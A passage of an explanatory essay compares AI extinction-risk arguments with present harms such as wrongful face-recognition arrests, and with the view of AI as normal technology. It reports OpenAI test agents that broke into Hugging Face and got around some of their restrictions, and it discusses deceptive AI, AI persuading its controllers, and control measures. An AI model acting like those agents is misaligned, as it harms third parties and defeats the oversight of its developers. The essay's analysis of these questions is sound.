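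AI Impacts, which ran that survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Two other studies covered large catastrophes instead of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in May and June 2026, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had experts rate 24 separate risks.

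| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers, three wordings combined | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean 18.2%; 51% of researchers gave 10% or more |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Catastrophe by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
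| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel, number not given | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The AI Impacts question combines death with disempowerment, so a researcher who expects people to survive as comfortable dependants could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. The question also has no end date, which makes the result hard to compare with Hubinger's ten-year timeframe.

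Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on survey answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. Their answers to these two similar questions were 56 years apart, so their answers about extinction are probably unstable too.

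Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, for example, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before the discussion began. On the other hand, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics misunderstand its methods and so underestimate its robustness.

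*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and got a median of 10%, with most answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This adds little to the human estimates, since the models were trained on writing that includes them.

Researchers who give a high estimate do not always put extinction first. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 survey, 34% wanted faster AI progress and 34% slower. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys may not be comparable.

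### Are the probabilities only guesses?

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Hinton partly agrees: he told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Assigning probabilities to the four premises shows how uncertain any estimate of the overall risk is. Someone who gives the first premise an 80% chance, and each of the others 50% if the earlier ones hold, arrives at 10%. Starting at 50% and giving each of the others 20% produces 0.4%. Neither set of guesses is absurd, yet one result is 25 times the other. *The Economics of p(doom)* also divides the risk into four components, though not the same four, and reports that no known survey has asked experts about them separately.

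Experts may also disagree because some have not studied the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. But people who already fear extinction are more likely to become AI safety specialists, which weakens the case for trusting specialists over researchers who know less about the subject.

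The usual reply is that a government that refuses to guess still has to decide what to do, and if it ignores the risk, it acts as if the probability were close to zero, which is also a guess. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody has access to an objective probability but argues that expert estimates are still useful for setting policy. This is a convincing reason to take the risk seriously but a less convincing one to put extinction first, because the table shows that the ranking can reverse within the range of plausible guesses.

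### Can tiny chances outweigh everything?

In 2013 Bostrom calculated that, if the future could hold 10 million billion lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Critics see such results as a sign that the method is flawed, because anyone who can imagine a large enough loss could demand unlimited resources to prevent it, however unlikely it was. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. His imaginary mugger threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people.

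Yudkowsky and others who share his fears reply that they don't consider the chance tiny. People insure their houses even though the chance of a fire is much lower than 1%, and Hubinger's estimate for people alive today is above 10%. A critic can answer that the relevant figure is how much a particular piece of work reduces the risk. In the table, removing a thousandth of a 1% risk gives the funder's money a one in 100,000 chance of saving the world, and otherwise the money achieves nothing.

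One response, ignoring all chances below some limit, could lead a thousand funders to do nothing when together they could remove the whole risk, because each alone would make a negligible difference. It seems more sensible to judge the effort as a whole, as people do with voting or vaccination. The objection is therefore strong against Bostrom's calculation but fairly weak against anyone who thinks the risk is several per cent and counts only living people.

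People with very high estimates face a different difficulty, because if nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Hubinger says, it is unclear how much the risk would fall with more alignment research. This is one reason some of them would rather stop development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires a halt involving all the relevant companies and governments. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would permanently ban AI systems able to exceed human cognitive abilities, with 20-year prison terms for developers who violate the ban.

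## The case for putting present harms first

A ban on superintelligence would not help people whom AI systems have already harmed. AI ethics researchers put those people first. The best known include Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League; Deborah Raji, who studies how AI systems fail in use; and Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden administration's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

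People who put present harms first point out that these harms have already happened, so nobody needs a forecast to show that they exist. They also argue that the harms fall mostly on people with little power to avoid them, and that it is usually possible to identify who built the system or chose to use it.

In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru gave an early demonstration of unequal harm by testing three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misjudged about a third of darker-skinned women, while all three misjudged fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this gap. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of the test photographs, a program that failed on a third of them and on nobody else would still be more than 98% accurate.

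### Builders rather than machines

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement (2023) for the DAIR Institute, which Gebru had founded. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

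They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language makes software sound responsible when the responsibility belongs to its builders. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for their products' output.

Companies have since become less open. The average score on an index of how much developers reveal about their models fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on training data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

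The statement called the powerful systems in the letter imaginary. That claim is harder to defend now that hundreds of agents have broken into Hugging Face. But the incident supports the statement's point about responsibility, since OpenAI's staff designed the faulty test and missed the warnings.

Mitchell also told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a separate, factual question, which researchers have since tested in experiments.

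### Who decides what counts as safe

Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in *Science* in 2023 that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* reproduces their observation that big AI companies were funding safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes their main claim that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, so making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values.

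This claim goes further than saying that AI makes mistakes. Suppose a housing office uses software to rank applicants, and the software does exactly what the office wants. An applicant near the bottom can't find out why she is there, and no official can explain it to her. Nelson and Lazar would count this as a safety problem even though nothing malfunctioned, because she has lost her means of challenging a decision by her own government.

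Official definitions of AI safety conflict. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a matter of safety, with SB 1047, a California bill that dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A hiring program that turned away qualified women could comply with SB 1047 but violate the Blueprint. Wang also cites Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, who asked during the Bletchley summit: if an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit faked photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

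AI ethics researchers want affected people to help settle such questions. The DAIR statement lists artists, gig workers, immigrants under automated border surveillance, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. It says the decision should not be left to academics, because many depend on Silicon Valley for money. Nelson (2025) likewise argued in *Three Fallacies*, a speech to heads of state in Paris, that the people whose lives AI could change must be involved, and that markets alone will not deliver its benefits.

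The principle is attractive, but it doesn't establish that present harms come first. A loss of control would affect everyone alive, and hardly any of them have a say in how companies build frontier models. Someone who fears extinction could therefore make the same demand for a public voice.

Nelson also called the trade-off between safety and progress a false choice, because environmental standards led to the catalytic converter and aviation rules led to safer aircraft. Her examples show that regulation can encourage invention, but not that it always will.

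### *Concrete Problems*, revisited

Much of this argument depends on a claim about causes, which Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested on real cases in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot and looked for a real failure that fitted each.

For safe exploration, they chose the fatal Uber crash of 2018 and a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 involving a Tesla on autopilot. Both companies were using public roads to improve systems they expected to make mistakes. Both cars had a human who could take over, which is a common technical safeguard.

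Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden the system at any moment, but he had come to rely on it too much. The car measured his attentiveness by how he handled the steering wheel, a method investigators found ineffective.

Their example of scalable oversight is a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system drew on official guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and no doctor trusted it enough to use it on real patients. A related IBM product for genetics did better, because genetic data are consistent and well structured. The important decision here was which medical task to give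 to machine learning.

Raji and Dobbe depart furthest from the cleaning robot example when they discuss side effects. Nobody wanted the robot to break the vase, but a company may know about a side effect and accept it because the harm falls on other people. Their examples include the millions of faces needed to train face recognition software, and the poorly paid workers who label disturbing images.

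They conclude that investigators rarely blame such failures on a technical malfunction, and more often blame the way people and organisations interact with the system. A sociotechnical approach studies the technology, people and organisations together. Dobbe (2025) has since made the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

We can't infer how often failures have organisational causes from a few cases picked to match a list of problems. Technical faults also played a part in these cases. The Tesla, for example, could not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. But the cases do establish that a safety feature achieves little if nobody uses it properly. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are a more recent example of an organisational cause.

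### A wrongful arrest

Face recognition software converts a face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for each photograph in a database, and returns the closest matches. It can return a close match even when the person the police want isn't in the database.

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to defraud banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. West Fargo police ran a photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI's facial recognition software, which matched it to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother living about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors* reports that West Fargo police forwarded the match to detectives in Fargo but did not send it to prosecutors.

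A Fargo detective compared footage of the suspect with Lipps's driving licence photo and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). He then sought a nationwide warrant. US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting.

She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail or an interview. Officers then took her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the case on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports her claim that she had meanwhile lost her home, car and belongings.

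Looking at more pictures of Lipps did little to confirm the match, because the software had already picked her out for her resemblance to the woman on the card. Even accurate software can return mostly wrong matches when the database is large. For example, if the software wrongly matched one photograph in a million, a search of photographs of 10 million people would return about ten innocent people. If the thief were in the database too, a match chosen at random from the eleven would have a one in eleven chance of being right, and if she weren't, every match would be wrong. Software ten times as accurate would return about one innocent person, which would raise the chance to one in two at best.

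Bank records are a much better check, because an innocent lookalike has no particular reason to have been in Fargo on the right days. A better algorithm would produce fewer false leads, but it wouldn't make a detective look for other kinds of evidence.

Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Her complaint alleges that the detective ignored a tattoo on her neck that the suspect did not have. Fargo's police chief had admitted "missteps" in March, but the city denies that it broke the law or that its detective relied only on the match. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city also acknowledged having no written policy on face recognition and no training of its own. In December the city asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to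 dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

A similar arrest took place in Reno, where a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying a valid driving licence with a different name from the banned man's, but a police officer arrested him anyway. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

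By September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police use of technology, knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, since a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says some officers deliberately keep no notes on their use of AI. The known victims are mostly Black, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Sixteen cases are too few to measure how unequal the risk is, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches police ran.

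### Counting incidents

According to Stanford HAI, the two main collections of AI incidents select incidents differently. At the AI Incident Database, human editors review submitted reports and decide whether AI was involved enough to include them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news stories in several languages.

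| Source | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 |
| OECD monitor | January 2026, its peak month | 435 |
| OECD monitor | Monthly average over six months | 326 |

The database's count rose by 55% in a year. It had stayed below 100 a year until 2022. The OECD monitor now logs almost as many incidents in a month as the database's editors recorded in all of 2025, so the totals depend heavily on how incidents are collected. The editors are also still adding cases from earlier years.

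Both collections depend on somebody publishing a report. The database is skewed towards English-language media and high-profile cases, and probably misses many incidents in less accessible regions. Growing press interest in AI would raise the counts even if harm stayed constant. A survey of businesses for the AI Index provides a partial check on these counts. The share of firms reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those firms the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

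The same bias may hide many of the harms that concern AI ethics researchers most. An arrest at gunpoint makes the news, but a program that slightly lowers thousands of job applicants' chances may never be noticed, even by the applicants. Incidents also vary in size, from one person's arrest to a wave of fraud with many victims.

The AI Index does not separate accidental from intentional harm in its totals, so they don't show which is more common. Of the three incidents from 2025 that it describes, two were deliberate frauds, one using faked videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong and the other using copies of a bankrupt retailer's website. In the third, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after the company relaxed its filters. This looks like an accident, though critics thought the result was predictable.

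### Will courts and markets correct present harms?

People who put extinction first can accept all this and reply that society can respond to such harms through lawsuits, lost business and legislation, but no one would be left to respond after an extinction. *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* lists the capacity to "cause irreversible damage" among the features that set advanced AI apart from other technologies, and argues that governments therefore need to prepare measures in advance.

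There is evidence that correction works. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit over a similar arrest proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Fargo's police now limit who may use face recognition and require specialist state or federal agencies to review its results.

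But correction is slow and incomplete. Police arrested Osorio in 2024, and two years later he had won only the right to continue his case. West Fargo still uses Clearview's software and lends it to other forces. Market pressure did not protect Lipps, because the software's customer was a police department.

Raji and Dobbe add that companies change their practices mainly where the law gives people a remedy. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and researchers showed they could identify people in the data. American law protects video records unusually well, so subscribers could sue, and Netflix cancelled a follow-up contest. Screen addiction carries much less legal risk, and Raji and Dobbe say it has not meaningfully changed what companies do.

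Present harms will not necessarily be corrected if no one works on them. Lipps and Osorio needed lawyers, and both cases depended on records that happened to clear them. Compensation from a court also cannot undo the loss of a home or half a year in jail.

This answers the claim that present harms will be fixed without special effort, but not the argument from scale. A rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest would cost little and almost certainly help, but it might spare only a few dozen people from wrongful arrest. A funder who trusts the more hopeful estimates of what work on preventing extinction can achieve would still choose that work. She would prefer the arrest rule only if she doubted those estimates or believed that society owes more to people it is already harming than a count of expected deaths would suggest. AI ethics researchers tend to hold both views.

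## The case for treating AI like other technologies

Like AI, aircraft, medicines and power stations harm some people now and could harm many at once. Societies deal with both dangers through standards, inspectors, insurers and courts, and some people think AI needs nothing fundamentally different. They include researchers who want AI safety to become part of safety science, the older discipline that studies accidents in engineered systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who have built a general account of AI's future around the idea. They accept that AI can cause harm but think its dangers can be understood without a special theory.

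### Safety as engineers define it

In safety science, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, call this a dominant definition, especially in industry, although people now apply the word "safety" to much more.

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, for example as an expected number of deaths. A regulator may still be stricter about one large accident than about several small ones with the same expected total. Engineers identify the ways a system could cause harm, analyse how likely and how severe each one is, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. Removing all risk is usually impossible and the acceptable level differs between industries, so this last step involves a value judgement.

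Epic, an American medical-records company, sells a tool that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. One reason for the gap was that the model used a record of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

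Suppose a hospital has 600 cases of sepsis a year. The tool correctly warns of 200, misses 400 and also raises 1,600 false alerts. The hospital identifies two hazards and estimates their effects (all the figures here are invented):

| Hazard | Events a year | Chance that an event does serious harm | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see no alert, assume the patient is well and start treatment late | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 deaths |
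| A false alert leads a doctor to give unneeded antibiotics | 160 | 1 in 80 | 2 severe reactions |

Unneeded antibiotics are eight times as common as late treatment, but late treatment is the greater risk because it kills. If the tool's correct alerts save three lives a year, it prevents one more death than it causes, but it also causes two severe reactions. The hospital still has to decide whether that is acceptable, and whether another nurse would save more people for the same money.

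The hospital can then reduce the risk. If it kept up routine checks and told staff not to rely on the absence of an alert, late treatments might fall from 20 to five, and expected deaths from two to 0.5. It could also run the tool silently for a few months before anyone acted on its alerts, which would expose the cases it misses. Neither measure changes the model, but Epic could retrain it without the antibiotics record. Its test results would then look worse but be closer to its performance on a ward.

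This works because hospitals see enough sepsis to estimate the numbers. Nobody has comparable records for a permanent loss of control, but engineers can still look for ways it might happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a method that treats an organisation and its technology as layers of control, and looks for places where that control could fail. For example, a manager may have the power to stop a test but receive no reports about what the agents are doing. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum post based on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, describes loss of control as a process rather than a single moment. By that standard, OpenAI had begun to lose control when its staff missed the warnings in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The method can find weaknesses but can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe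 is, so it doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing one.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to important technologies like electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs, and that its effects on society will take decades. The interviewer in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) replies that something on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. That is a fair objection to the name, but Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI matter more.

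The slow timetable rests on a distinction between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines, and the benefits took almost 40 years to appear in productivity figures. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. The share has surely risen since. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each step was safe enough before they took the next.

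Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control mainly by limiting what AI systems can do. They think it is more practical to stop a system from gaining power than to make its goals safe. People who fear superintelligence work on its goals because they tend to assume that a very capable system will gain power whatever anyone does. To limit a program, a company can give it access only to the files its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose to a less careful rival.

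This confidence depends partly on a prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion excludes small gifts to charity, which people often make willingly. If it is wrong, a system might persuade the people who control its access to give it more.

### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

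Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to accidents relies on companies losing money when they are careless. Among self-driving companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads the field, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media turned out worse, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular feed and regulators were slow. Hiring software may have the same problem, since applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

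Misuse is harder for the view that AI should be treated like other technologies, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) concedes this in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify exceptional restrictions. To deal with misuse, the paper favours resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful models.

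Controls on nuclear weapons work as well as they do because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best restricted ones. If a restriction is the main defence, one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat it everywhere. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can catch a would-be poisoner whichever AI model he used, and even if he used none. In computer security, automatic tools have been finding flaws for years on a scale that people can't match. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

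Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger justification for restrictions that respond to anticipated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They point to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

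The history also shows that the transition can be painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the coordination that resilience requires. If a hospital needs five years to replace its old software and attackers get a new capability within one, the hospital will become resilient too late. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, so they and many supporters of restricted releases could agree on a delay, provided defenders used the time to prepare.

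Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

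Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when the true risk may be zero and research might show this. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, no measurement will reveal whether there will be a nuclear war. They therefore favour research, and policies that help whether or not the danger is real. But the astronomers had seven years to take measurements, whereas nobody knows how long AI researchers have. The decisive evidence might also come only from the kind of system people fear.

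Their support for competition and openly released models could make matters worse if they are wrong. It is meant to keep any company or government from holding too much power, but they acknowledge that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend moving cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Does the safety movement do harm?

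Some critics go further and argue that the AI safety movement itself makes AI more dangerous. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (September 2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is pushing AI into the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He writes that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public without an understanding of AI or the tools to defend against its harmful uses. He also thinks the people building AI and the people warning about it share an almost religious belief in superintelligence. His example is AI 2027, a pair of scenarios by well-known figures in AI safety. In its hopeful ending, the US government merges the AI laboratories under presidential control and an AI eventually runs a world government.

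Petti is right that some safety measures concentrate power. A large company can afford lawyers and a licence more easily than a university can. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only those companies' researchers will have the access that safety work requires. Outsiders have found faults that companies missed or kept quiet about, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face analysis software.

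But the movement supports more than one policy. A permanent ban on superintelligence would bind OpenAI and Anthropic as well as their smaller rivals, and letting independent evaluators into the companies would make AI more open. Petti's account of where the fear comes from doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan says in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" from science fiction, about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. That comparison doesn't show the fear is mistaken either, because it leaves out the billions of dollars that companies are spending to build AI.

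Accelerationists want AI to advance faster because they expect better medicine, higher living standards and less dangerous work. According to Texas Public Radio, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that earlier automation created more jobs than it destroyed and that fears of extinction are overblown. He, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates and opposes advocates of regulation. Their allies on the "tech right" add that regulation could let China overtake the United States.

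If AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a year's delay would cause as many expected deaths as a one in 8,000 chance of extinction. The delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than that, which many of the experts surveyed would consider a small reduction. Slow adoption also weakens the accelerationists' case against delay, because new medicines still need trials and hospitals still need to change how they work. A year's pause in training models might therefore delay the benefits by much less than a year.

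The research organisation RAND describes competition with China over AI as five separate races, one of which is to manage large-scale risk. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI, so a country that neglected safety could build the best models and still lose much of their value.

### Speed and precedent

Institutions may not adapt quickly enough for any of this to work. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that people have had over a century to develop transport safety standards, and that in the early decades of the car hardly anyone held manufacturers responsible for safety. Many people died in the meantime. AI companies now release new models within months of each other. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that what matters is how fast people put AI to consequential use, and that this happens much more slowly. This is convincing for hospitals and courts, but the agents that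 attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

AI could also be very dangerous even if it changes the economy slowly. For example, a country's unemployment rate could stay normal right up to a disastrous cyberattack. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about jobs, but argues that this doesn't show people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

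Other critics say that history has no close parallel to an agent that chooses its own next step. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person working remotely can do on a computer. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive also called it unprecedented. That description suits both companies, because failing to prevent something is easier to excuse if it had never happened before. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because treating software like a person obscures more important issues.

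One partial precedent is the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988. It copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them, which he apparently did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a good analogy for what may be about to happen. But the worm could use only the few methods its author had written into it, while OpenAI's agents found new methods and shared them. In that respect the agents were more like dishonest employees, whom companies have long restrained with limited access and audits. However, 700 agents joined the same break-in within hours, and companies rarely have to deal with that many employees doing so.

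### Their response to the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views in September 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they write that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as computer security. They now think it plausible that AI will shift the balance in computer security towards attackers, and they call for urgent action.

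These are large concessions. In the paper-clip example, owners discover bad behaviour while the stakes are low, but at OpenAI the damage was caused by the very test meant to measure a dangerous ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold the rest of their view. Many AI safety researchers saw the incidents as a failure of alignment, while security specialists mostly saw ordinary negligence. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with the security specialists. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI did not use them. But they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they want more money for research on control, for turning that research into usable tools, and for making sure companies adopt them. They expect extra money to achieve more in these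 areas than in alignment research.

That advice is reasonable even for someone who fears extinction, since restrictions can limit an agent whose goals are wrong. The two sides disagree about how long restrictions will keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough. The agents at OpenAI got around some of their restrictions, which supports the pessimists' view, but those restrictions were weaker than they could have been.

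Narayanan and Kapoor also see support for their prediction that AI's dangers will appear gradually. Agents misbehaved publicly while they were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. Yet the early warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, not OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is an open question whether the outcry will change how companies behave, and that this is a test of their approach. The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic since then were voluntary, and neither company yet faces the clear legal liability that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

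## Does the division between accidents and misuse hold?

Alignment researchers and security specialists disagreed about the attack on Hugging Face partly because neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes it well. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, but staff had seen warning signs, and the agents that carried it out were following a plan. Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the two words together misrepresent most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI.

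Krueger compares that risk to climate change. People who burn coal don't want to warm the planet, but they aren't surprised when it warms. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit. Calling the resulting harm an "accident" suggests that it was unpredictable, while calling it "misuse" suggests malice.

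### Can people be to blame for an accident?

Several people replied that they did not hear "accident" that way. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months. People call those crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will just tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that make them careless.

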